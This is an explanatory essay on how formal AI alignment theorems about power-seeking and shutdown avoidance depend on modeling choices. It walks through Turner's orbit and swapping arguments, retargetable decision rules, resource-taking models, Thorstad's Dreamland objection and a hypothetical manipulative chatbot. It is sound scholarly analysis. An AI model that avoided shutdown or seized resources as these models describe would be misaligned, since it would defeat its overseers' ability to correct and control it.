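# How far formal results in AI alignment depend on their modeling assumptions

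## What a formal alignment result is and how to test its assumptions

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A formal result in alignment is a theorem about a mathematical model of an artificial agent, and researchers have been proving such theorems for roughly a decade. Some concern agents that gain power or avoid shutdown. Others concern agents trained on an imperfect measure of success, or ways to build an agent that accepts correction. People cite these results when they argue about how dangerous advanced AI would be and which safety methods could work.

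Every formal alignment theorem holds within a model that specifies what the agent can do, what it can value and how it chooses. A formalization is a mathematical model, with its definitions, that represents an informal question. A modeling choice is a decision in building the formalization that could reasonably have been made differently. Two researchers who start from the same concern can make different modeling choices and correctly prove opposite conclusions.

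### A robot with three destinations

A robot in a hall can go to the library, go to the workshop or switch itself off, and it then stays in that state for good. This is a small example of a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent from one state to another (sometimes with an element of chance), and a reward, which is a number the agent collects in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The robot has three policies because it has a choice only in the hall.

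Let the hall carry a reward of 0, Off a reward of 1, the library 2 and the workshop 3. The robot collects a reward at every time step, forever, so the totals would be infinite without some correction. The usual one is discounting. A reward *t* steps in the future counts for γ^*t* times its face value, where the discount rate γ is a number below 1. The value of a policy is then

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

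With γ = 0.9, going to the library is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + …, which comes to 18. The workshop is worth 27 and Off is worth 9. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, so the optimal policy here is to go to the workshop.

Even the discount rate can change the answer. Suppose the robot has to cross a corridor with zero reward to reach the workshop, so it arrives one step later. At γ = 0.9, the workshop is still better, with a value of 24.3 against 18 for the library. At γ = 0.5, the library is better, with 2 against 1.5 for the workshop.

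Other papers don't use step-by-step rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees, in which an agent passes through a finite series of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice. Together, the strategy and the tree determine a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

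Suppose the workshop door jams one time in four, and when it does, the robot drains its battery trying to open it. Heading for the workshop is now a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Workshop and a 1/4 chance of Off. With the same utilities of 3, 2 and 1 as before, its expected utility is 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5, which is still higher than the certain 2 from the library. If the door opened only four times in ten, the expected utility would fall to 1.8, and an expected-utility maximizer would choose the library.

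### From a worry to a theorem, and back

The informal worry behind many of these results is that a capable agent would resist shutdown, whatever its goal, because it can achieve very little once it is off. This worry is one case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful.

To prove that a capable agent resists shutdown whatever its goal, a researcher has to replace each word of the claim with a mathematical object. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaces "capable" with "follows an optimal policy". Shutdown becomes a state with no exit, like Off on the map where a robot in a hall can go to Off or to either of two rooms. "Resists" becomes "takes an action that leads elsewhere", and "whatever its goal" becomes a count over goals. The hall's reward doesn't affect the count, because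 the robot collects it in any case. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three destinations in six ways, each of which is a different goal. The set of all goals obtained by swapping one goal's rewards in this way is called its orbit. Off has the highest reward in two of the six goals and a room does in the other four, so most goals in the orbit favor staying on. The same holds for any three different rewards, and with *n* rooms instead of two, only one goal in *n* + 1 favors Off.

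That is a theorem, if a tiny one. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general relative of it, about keeping options open.

Applying the theorem to real systems requires a separate argument that the proof does not supply. Someone has to argue that trained systems choose roughly as optimal agents do, that training produces goals in roughly the proportions given by the count, and that real shutdown resembles one room among several. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three informal claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power raises the chance that an agent achieves its goals. The second is that agents will pursue power, which does not follow from the first because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank. The third claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs,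 is much stronger. It holds that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues give a similar caution in their conclusion, writing that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A proof can be flawless and leave the informal question exactly where it was. Define an "aligned" robot as one that gives Off the highest reward of the three. Then:

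1. The robot follows its optimal policy.
2. Going to Off is worth 27, and no other destination is worth more than 18.
3. Therefore every aligned robot switches itself off.

The argument is valid, but it assumes by definition that training would produce such a robot, which is the question people wanted answered.

Checking a proof by computer does not test whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, written in the proof-checking language Lean, as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. The theorem states that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms behaves as if it maximized expected utility. Lean verifies that this conclusion follows from the axioms, but the proof does not show whether any given AI system has preferences that satisfy them.

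Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that studies agents mathematically. In *Agent foundations*, Altair grants that a theorem can be valid without reflecting anything in reality and that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair nonetheless sees little use for experiments and points to the theory of computation, which people developed largely by thinking. One reader replied that computation may be an unusually lucky case, since many intuitive notions have never yielded a neat formal theory, and that mathematical rigor gives no reason for confidence until someone has shown that the model fits the problem. The reader's last point is the stronger one. The theory of computation became well established because its definitions turned out to match what machines do, which does not show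 that definitions of agency match real agents.

### Choices that recur

Six modeling choices come up again and again in this literature.

The most basic assumption is what utilities are assigned to. In the robot's MDP, each state has a utility, and the total is a discounted sum. Tarsney assigns utilities to final outcomes. They could also be assigned to whole histories, so that reaching the library by one route has a different utility from reaching it by another. Those histories could include the agent's own actions. Tarsney regards the discounted sum as a fairly specific assumption about an agent's final goals and lists it among the limits of earlier power-seeking theorems.

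A closely related modeling choice is how finely to divide outcomes. The robot's map has one off state and two rooms, but the mathematics also allows a map with a separate off state for each position of the robot's arm. Any argument that counts outcomes will produce a different result on that map.

Counting every goal in an orbit equally is a choice, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some goals than others. Tarsney makes a related assumption. His "randomly generated" utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, no region of possible functions has zero probability, and functions that rate every outcome equally have zero probability. These conditions express complete ignorance about the agent's goals. People who have trained the agent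 know something about its goals, though how much they can infer from the training is far from settled. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks researchers in its agenda to critically examine the theoretical assumptions of existing models of training.

The modeler also chooses how the agent makes decisions. Optimal policies are convenient to reason about, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximization "undeniably a substantive assumption". Some conclusions still hold under different decision rules. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli consider rules ranging from optimal to random and find that many of them still tend to produce power-seeking.

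Many models also include a person, whose behavior the modeler must specify. The robot's map has nobody on it, and the robot works its own switch. In the off-switch game, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes it, an AI assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for the human, or shut itself off. The human gets a turn only if the assistant waits, and then either lets it act or turns it off. Whether waiting is a good move depends on what the human knows and how well the human chooses. Assumptions about the human also matter in debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, notes that debate's guarantees rely on a judge who is correct and unbiased.

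Last, a claim may cover some cases, most cases or all of them, and titles and summaries tend to blur the difference. In the definition that Turner and colleagues use, "most" means that at least as many members of each orbit satisfy the claim as satisfy its reverse, so a tie counts. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of claim: a random agent may be at least as likely to take the more powerful option, strictly more likely, or certain to take it. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), an impossibility paper, counts a system as safe only if someone can prove that it causes no catastrophe on *any* possible input. It also assumes that the tolerable error shrinks toward zero as capability grows. A reader who would accept a very low failure rate on the inputs a system will actually meet would need a different theorem.

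Nayebi considers a group of *N* agents, humans included, who must come to agree within a margin ε on *M* objectives, and proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs they must exchange at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, however clever they are. The framework drops several assumptions that earlier ones needed, such as shared starting beliefs. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for perfectly rational agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That is a fair inference for the same objectives and beliefs, but the bound is for the hardest objectives, and the ones people care about may be easier.

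### The test

We can test how a theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions by listing them, replacing one, and seeing how the conclusion changes. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving AI systems a shutdown goal, and says that a proof that this is safe would probably need strong assumptions, which should be instructive to spell out. A variant is a published version of a result with one or more assumptions changed. Robustness analysis, a term from the philosophy of science, means checking whether a conclusion holds across several models with different assumptions.

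The robot example can illustrate all five possible verdicts. Its original conclusion was that staying on is better under four out of six goals.

| Replacement | Goals that favor staying on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picks its best destination only nine times in ten | Staying on is likelier for 4 in 6 | Survives |
| Training makes each goal with Off on top 1.5 times as likely as any other goal | 4/7 of the probability, about 57% | Weakens |
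| The map has two off states | 1/2 | Disappears |
| The map has three off states | 2/5 | Reverses |
| A person holds the switch, and the robot can wait for that person's decision | Still 4 in 6 | Changes its meaning |

In the bottom row, a room still ranks first under four of the six goals. But "staying on" now covers both a robot that resists the person by disabling the switch and a robot that waits, without resisting, while the person decides to leave it running.

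An assumption is essential if replacing it weakens, removes or reverses the conclusion. Changing one assumption at a time shows which change affected the conclusion, but it can miss the effects of combinations. In the robot theorem, a weight of 1.5 only weakens the result and two off states only produce a tie, but together they reduce the share that favors staying on to 40%.

A reversal by itself proves little, because anyone can break a theorem with an implausible enough assumption. The second part of the test is therefore to ask whether the replacement assumption is at least as plausible as the original. This is a matter of judgment, and most of the disagreement is about it.

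Thorstad's "Dreamland" illustrates such a disagreement. Thorstad takes the kind of map that Turner and colleagues use and replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent might count sheep forever and can never leave. If the network is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favor entering it. A natural objection is that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with this objection but points out that it gives up counting states, the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive in the first place.

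The original map, with its single off state, may still be the more accurate one if the differences between rooms matter to an agent's goals and the differences between ways of being off mostly don't. That is plausible for many goals, but it is an additional assumption about what agents value that is not part of the theorem. The weights in the table also depend on an assumption from outside the theorem. The robot theorem stands if training makes shutdown-friendly goals no likelier, weakens if it makes them 1.5 times as likely, and reverses if it makes them three times as likely. Only evidence about training can settle the number.

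## The theorem that most goals favor keeping options open

The count of the robot's goals was a small version of the best-known formal result on power-seeking, which Turner and colleagues proved for finite Markov decision processes. Suppose one action leaves the agent with a matching copy of every option that another action would leave it, and perhaps some extra ones. Then, under certain conditions on how the options are matched, the first action is optimal for at least as many goals in every orbit as the second. An orbit is the set of goals produced by permuting one goal's rewards among the states.

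### Measuring options and power

To compare options without fixing a goal, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes from the hall to the library and stays there spends 1 unit of discounted time in the hall and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 units in the library. The policy's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward, here 1 × 0 + 9 × 2 = 18. Changing the goal changes only the rewards, because the visit distribution depends only on the map and the policy. An agent's options at a state are all the visit distributions it can produce from there.

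The paper's main example is a map with three ways out of the starting state. Going left leads through an entrance to two rooms. The agent can stay in the lower left room for good, but it has to leave the upper left room after one step and return to the lower one. Going right leads through another entrance to two more rooms, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The third way leads to shutdown, which the agent can't leave.

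Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is an average of how well an optimal agent can do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the optimal policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward at s, and E is the average over goals drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent collects for starting there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

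Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. From the lower right room, the agent can settle in whichever right-hand room has the higher reward. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the lower right room's POWER is 2/3 at any discount rate.

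The lower left room's POWER falls in between. On odd steps the agent can be in the better of the two left rooms, for an average reward of 2/3. On even steps it has to be in the lower room, where the average is 1/2. Weighting the steps by the discount rate gives POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

This definition is a modeling choice. An older measure, called empowerment, depends in a deterministic world on how many different observations the agent can reach in *n* steps. Turner and colleagues show a map on which empowerment keeps changing as *n* alternates between odd and even. POWER has no such arbitrary horizon, but it depends on the distribution of goals. If shutdown is the only state that any goal in the distribution rewards, shutdown has the most POWER on the map.

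### The swapping argument

Orbits let Turner and colleagues compare two actions without choosing a single distribution of goals. The example map has eight states, so a goal that gives each state a different reward has 40,320 versions in its orbit.

One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. On the example map, the swap exchanges each state on the left with its counterpart on the right. Staying in the lower left room becomes staying in the lower right room, and alternating between the left rooms becomes alternating between the right ones. The same swap does not turn every option on the right into one on the left, because an agent can stay in the upper right room but not in the upper left one.

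Now take any goal under which going left is optimal and going right is worse, and swap the rewards in the same way:

1. Everything the agent could collect on the left is now available on the right. So going right is now worth at least as much as going left was before.
2. Everything the agent can now collect on the left was available on the right before the swap. So going left is now worth no more than going right was before.
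3. Going left used to be worth more than going right, so going right is now worth more than going left.
4. Shutdown keeps its old reward and did no better than going left before, so it does no better than going right now.

The swap never maps two different goals to the same goal, so each goal that favors left has its own partner that favors right. The goals that favor left therefore cannot outnumber those that favor right.

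More goals can favor going right than going left, because some goals favor right both before and after the swap. Suppose the upper right room has a reward of 1, the lower left room 0.7 and every other state 0. At γ = 0.9, going right is worth 8.1 and going left 5.67. After the swap, the reward of 1 is in the upper left room, where the agent can collect it only every second step. Going left is then worth about 4.26 and going right 5.67.

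The result also covers goals drawn at random. If every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, swapping states leaves that distribution unchanged, so the distribution is the only member of its orbit. Going right is then at least as likely to be optimal as going left. The result does not settle whether orbits are informative about the goals that real systems are likely to have.

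Similar arguments show that the lower right room has at least as much POWER as the lower left one for most distributions in every orbit. But optimal agents don't always head for the state with the most POWER. An early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, corrects that misreading of a first version of the theorem with an example that Rohin Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterward. Trade school keeps all three careers open, so it has more POWER. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal for most goals. For a map that fits this story, Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of 3/4 for the trade-school state and 2/3 for the college state when the agent doesn't discount the future, but going directly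 to the college state is optimal with probability 2/3.

### Which maps qualify

The college example breaks one condition of the version of the theorem that holds at every discount rate. That version requires that the agent can reach the states the two actions lead to only by taking one of those actions right away. The example meets this condition because the student has no other choices. The options that follow one action must also contain a copy of those that follow the other, with the same timing. The example fails this condition because a student who goes to trade school first reaches the college careers a step later, so the trade-school options don't contain a copy of the college ones. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy.

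A second version is easier to apply, but it covers only agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. The time such an agent takes to reach a state doesn't affect its average, so only the states it keeps visiting matter. This version requires the set of long-run patterns on one side to contain a copy of the set on the other, and any other pattern that could be best for some goal to share no states with either set. It settles the choice between two actions when they lead to separate sets of patterns. It doesn't settle the college example, because both choices can lead to the college careers.

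The shutdown result follows from this version. If there are at least three states where the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, ending up somewhere else is optimal for more goals in some orbits and for fewer in none. The agent may still *enter* that state, as a robot may pass through the center of a room without idling there. Shutdown is different because the model gives it no exit, so entering it means staying. If people could restart the agent, this last step would not follow.

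Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing its score with arbitrary rewards for states. In their example, a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Not going left is therefore optimal for most reward functions. For discounted agents, they prove that an action that strictly gains POWER without discounting still does so when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether the action also stays optimal for most reward functions.

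Without the symmetry, most goals can favor the choice that leaves fewer options. Suppose the robot can leave the hall only by switching off or by taking one of two unreliable elevators. The first goes to the library 70% of the time and to the workshop 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Assigning rewards of 10, 9 and 0 to Off and the two rooms in every possible order gives six goals. Off is optimal when its reward is 10, and also when its reward is 9, because the better elevator then averages only 7. So four of the six goals favor Off, even though staying on offers two options and switching off is only one. The symmetry fails because no swap of states can turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so the elevators don't contain a copy of Off.

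Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the symmetry, and they hope for a theorem about options that are "almost similar". Without one, the result does not cover many pairs of actions. Tarsney, using a different framework, concludes that the convergence claim is partly true but may have limited predictive use, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power.

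### From open options to taking resources

The theorem concerns one agent on a fixed map, so an agent that keeps more rooms open does not take them from anybody. In their discussion section, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They offer this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Thorstad (2024) makes this gap a main objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, because keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are not the same as seeking power over people.

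An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), does model resources directly. It divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every final state of that region.

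Benson-Tilsen and Soares's central concept is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need some resources up front but never loses any and yields new ones along the way. Solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to build them are an example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a strategy gains nothing from a region to which the agent is indifferent, adding a cheap lunch there that uses only spare resources produces a strategy that is possible and does just as well.

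This proves only that taking the resources leaves the agent no worse off. To conclude that it will take them, we must also assume that its best plan elsewhere needs more resources than it already has. The objections to orbits don't apply to this model, because it doesn't rely on counting goals or on symmetry. But the model assumes that holding resources never hurts the agent, that the agent finds the best possible strategy, and that the agent is indifferent to the region in question. People can appear only as part of a region's fixed response to the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent would trade and cooperate only as long as this served its goals better than taking resources by force or other means. They present the theorems as a way to make an intuition precise and warn that readers who already share the intuition will find the theorems trivial.

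### Removing the assumption of optimality

Both models assume an agent that always finds the best strategy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes that assumption from the 2021 theorem and shows that the tendency remains without it.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" replaces optimality with retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation of the parameter turns every case in which the rule favors A into a case in which it favors B. If *n* different permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then every orbit contains at least *n* times as many parameters that favor B as parameters that favor A. The proof is the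 swapping argument again, but each parameter that favors A now has *n* partners that favor B instead of one.

In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible way gives six utility functions, two for each utility of death. Turner and Tadepalli calculate what four decision rules would do:

| Decision rule | Chance of survival if death has utility 10 | If 5 | If 0 |
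|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal: picks the highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational: usually picks higher utilities, at temperature 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | about 1 |
| Satisficer: picks at random among outcomes with utility of at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaged over the six utility functions, an agent following any rule in the table survives two-thirds of the time, which is the share of outcomes that require survival. No rule inherently favors one outcome over another, so each outcome is chosen equally often on average across all permutations of the utilities. An agent that minimizes utility shows the same tendency to survive as one that maximizes it.

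The satisficer's tendency is weaker than the average suggests. Survival is more likely than death under two of the six utility functions and equally likely under the other four. The theorem still holds, because death is never more likely. But "most goals favor survival" would be a misleading summary of this row.

Turner and Tadepalli also cover three other rules: choosing at random among the best options, drawing *k* options at random and taking the best of them, and quantilizing (choosing at random from a top fraction of the options). Their proof for quantilizers assumes all options start out equally likely. They then prove the result for every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided the larger set contains the necessary copies of the smaller one.

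Using several swaps also strengthens the original theorem. On the map with left and right rooms, an agent could stay forever in any of four states: shutdown, the lower left room and the two right rooms. If a goal gives shutdown a higher reward than the other three, swapping shutdown's reward with each of theirs in turn produces three different goals that favor avoiding shutdown. So for an agent that maximizes average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, up from the half that Turner and colleagues had proved. With *n* such swaps, the bound is *n*/(*n* + 1). Turner and Tadepalli suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions might make immediate death optimal in Pac-Man, though such bounds depend on how the modeler describes the outcomes.

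The conclusion still holds when the optimality assumption is replaced, so by the robot test that assumption is not essential. The replacement is also more plausible, since real agents often make mistakes or settle for good enough. So an objection to the theorem fails if it rests only on real agents not being optimal.

Retargetability is still an assumption, and some agents don't meet it, such as a rule that always chooses death whatever its parameter, or an agent that can't reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli's random rule picks a random *outcome* and then carries out a plan to reach it, which takes considerable skill. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

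Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the point with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items while avoiding traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing such games, never got the first key, so it never left the first room. Changing the rewards for items could not change its behavior, because it never collected one. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key has the higher reward, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. They also caution in a footnote that a trained network need not pursue the reward used to train it, and Turner later became more doubtful about applying these theorems to trained agents.

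## Power-seeking when outcomes are described differently

Turner and Tadepalli changed how the agent chooses but kept the list of possible outcomes fixed. Changing that list can have a larger effect, as in the example of the robot with extra off states. A modeler can usually list the outcomes of the same situation in several ways.

### An agent with a screen

Suppose an agent chooses "on" or "off" and then picks a letter, A or B, twice. After "on", a screen shows each letter as the agent picks it. After "off", the agent still picks letters, but the screen stays blank.

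How often "on" is best depends on which differences between outcomes can affect the agent's utility. Suppose first that utilities are defined over observation histories, meaning everything the screen shows from start to finish. "On" can lead to four of these (AA, AB, BA and BB) and "off" to only one, a screen that is blank both times. If each of the five histories has an independent random utility from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest utility, so "on" is best with probability 4/5.

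If an agent cares only about the final screen, AB and BB count as the same outcome, because both end with B. That leaves A, B and blank, and "on" is best with probability 2/3.

The agent's preferences might also depend on its own choices. An action history records which letters the agent picked, whether or not they appeared, so picking A then B in front of a blank screen differs from picking B then A. There are four action histories after "on" and four after "off", so "on" is best with probability 1/2. Also recording what the screen showed adds no histories, because the agent's choices already determine what appears.

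Removing detail can have the same effect. If the agent cares only about whether the screen is lit, each choice leads to a single outcome, and the probability is again 1/2.

| What the utilities attach to | Outcomes after "on" | Outcomes after "off" | Probability that "on" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Observation histories | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Final screens | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
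| Whether the screen is lit | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Action histories produce a tie because each goal that favors "on" can be paired with one that favors "off", by swapping the utility of each history after "on" with that of the history after "off" that has the same letters. Exactly half of the ways to assign eight different utilities to the eight histories therefore favor "on".

This swap doesn't work for goals about the screen. The screen is blank in all four histories after "off", so any such goal gives them the same utility, but the swap would usually give them different utilities. The tendency to choose "on" therefore comes from restricting goals to those that don't depend on what the agent does while the screen is blank.

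The differences grow as the agent gets more picks. With ten picks there are 1,024 observation histories after "on" and still only one after "off", so the probability that "on" is best is more than 99.9%. That probability stays at 2/3 for final screens and at 1/2 for action histories.

### Turner's comparison

Turner reached the same ranking while extending the 2021 theorem beyond Markov decision processes. Instrumental convergence is strong for utilities over observation histories, moderate for state-based rewards, and absent for utilities over histories that include the agent's actions.

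In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later choices don't affect the image. Staying alive leaves an enormous number of possible observation histories. Turner calculates that a randomly drawn utility function is less likely to favor dying than an atom picked at random from the whole universe is to be one particular atom.

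State-based rewards give a weaker result because an agent's average reward depends only on where it ends up, and there are exponentially fewer final images than histories. Turner concluded that giving a powerful optimizer a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function. When the utilities also cover the agent's actions, nothing favors staying alive, and Turner expects optimal behavior to look like random twitching. This argument assumes a deterministic environment. Turner doubted that randomness in the environment would create any interesting convergence but did not work that case out. The freedom to assign utility to actions also limits what coherence theorems, which derive a utility function from consistent choices, imply about an agent's behavior.

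A coarser description can also strengthen the result. Turner considers a small grid on which an agent can end up in one of two squares on the left or three on the right. The swapping argument guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favors going right. If reward depends only on the shape marked on the agent's square, and the left squares offer only a triangle while the right ones offer a circle and a star, the guarantee rises to at least two-thirds. But Turner notes that a description that is too coarse, with only two features, could produce an even split between surviving and dying where the full list of states favors survival by 1,000 to 1 or more.

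How people build a real system determines which of these descriptions fits it. Designers usually base rewards on features of the environment, such as points scored in a game, which is closest to the state-based case. But in some proposals, a person approves or disapproves of the agent's individual actions. An agent that cared about its own conduct in this way would be closer to the case in which Turner finds no convergence.

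### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland example still assigns rewards to states and replaces shutdown with a network of harmless, sheep-counting states. Once inside, the agent can never leave the network, but it can move from any state in it to any other in one step.

A large enough network contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right, so, as Thorstad points out, Turner and colleagues' theorem favors entering Dreamland at any discount rate. If the agent can also stay put in any Dreamland state, three states are enough for this map, one to match the entrance on the right and two to match the rooms behind it.

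The same change reverses the result for the agent with a screen. Suppose the modeler replaces the blank final screen with eight dark ones in slightly different shades of gray, and the agent can choose any of them after "off". Only two of the ten final screens now require "on", so the probability that "on" is best drops from 2/3 to 1/5. How the modeler divides outcomes is therefore an essential assumption.

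Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorem to predict that agents will avoid shutdown. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily fix the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would value such similar states similarly. But then a designer could replace a single shutdown state with a large network without much effect on behavior, so we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from a map that shows it as one state. Thorstad objects more strongly to this second reply in an earlier version of the argument, saying that once we have to discuss how agents evaluate states, we can no longer use most of Turner and colleagues' results.

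The prediction that most agents would enter Dreamland is hard to defend. Dreamland attracts only agents whose goals distinguish between harmless states. A robot that wants to get to the workshop gains nothing from choosing which sheep to count, even if it is told about Dreamland. The prediction follows from the theorem only because goals that depend on such differences are given as much weight as any others.

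The better reply is that some descriptions match what agents care about more closely than others. It preserves more of the theorem than Thorstad allows, because a modeler can group outcomes that differ in no way the agent cares about and then apply the swapping argument to the groups, as Turner did with the shapes on the grid. This requires the same extra assumption as the robot's single off state, that agents distinguish more finely among the ways of staying on than among the ways of being off. If agents care about neither kind of difference, only whether the screen is lit matters, and the result is a tie.

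This assumption doesn't have to hold for every goal. Suppose that some fraction *p* of goals treat the eight dark screens as separate outcomes with independent utilities, and the rest treat them as one. The probability that "on" is best is then

(1 − *p*) × 2/3 + *p* × 1/5

This is above 1/2 as long as *p* is below 5/14 (about 36%). More shades would lower this limit, but never below 25%, because even if none of the goals that distinguish the shades favored "on", two-thirds of the other goals still would.

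### The dispute over who chooses the map

People argued about the same problem on alignment forums in 2020 and 2021, before Thorstad wrote about Dreamland. One critic of Turner's work imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the blog in the state, different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The map becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent across states, every state has the same POWER. The critic later generalized the example, arguing that anyone can add a log of the agent's actions to a model, and that it would be strange if a log that affects nothing else could determine whether agents seek power.

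Turner had once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modeling decisions, but rejected this view in *MDPs are not subjective* (2021). A trained policy receives an encoded state, such as a Pac-Man screen, and returns an encoded action. These encodings and the environment's behavior determine the Markov decision process. Someone who says that death by the red ghost is actually "5 googolplex" different states is making a claim about the encoding, which others can check and which is false for Pac-Man. Turner grants that if it were true, optimal policies "really would tend to 'die' immediately". This is the same answer as accepting that agents would enter Dreamland, but limited to agents whose encoding contains all those states.

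Another reader objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the ghost and surviving indefinitely. Avoiding the ghost would then leave no more options than dying. The reader still thought that most reasonable encodings would give similar answers, because designers want few enough states to keep the model simple but enough for the agent to perform well. Turner replied that the theory doesn't need one correct encoding. To predict what future agents will do, we can combine the environment's dynamics with our beliefs about which designs people will build and which rewards they will use with each design.

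Turner conceded that most goals favor no particular action once the model includes the action log. But goals from the original model don't depend on the log, so they favor the same behavior as before. The count changes only because the log adds goals that depend on its contents. Turner also pointed out that the log would have to keep recording the agent's choices even after an explosion had destroyed the agent, which a security camera could not do. The critic answered that an artificial log isn't necessary. If a state gives the position of every atom and the laws of physics let us work out the past from the present, the state usually already contains a record of the agent's actions. By the end, both expected the goals of real AI systems to be much more structured than random rewards on such states.

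Turner and the critic discussed a chatbot whose state is all the text so far and which can keep writing even after the customer has closed the browser. They agreed that every state in this model has the same POWER. The critic thought that a capable enough chatbot might still manipulate the customer and gain control of resources. Turner replied that this scenario uses a different model, one that includes the wider world. If the chatbot can gain resources or people can shut it off, the map is no longer a regular tree, and POWER changes.

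Turner was right that once the agent exists, a modeler can't draw just any map. But an encoding determines only which differences an agent's goals *could* depend on. An agent with a camera could value two images differently because of a single pixel, though few designers would want it to. If we count every difference the encoding allows, we include a huge number of goals that nobody is likely to give a machine.

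### Choosing a description without assuming the answer

Our ignorance of the agent's goals gives us no reason to choose one description of the outcomes over another. Tarsney expresses this ignorance with a symmetry condition that starts from a fixed, finite set of outcomes. The condition gives "on" a probability of 4/5 if the outcomes are the screen's five observation histories, but 1/2 if they are the eight action histories. Rejecting the action histories because they make power-seeking disappear would assume what the theorem is supposed to establish.

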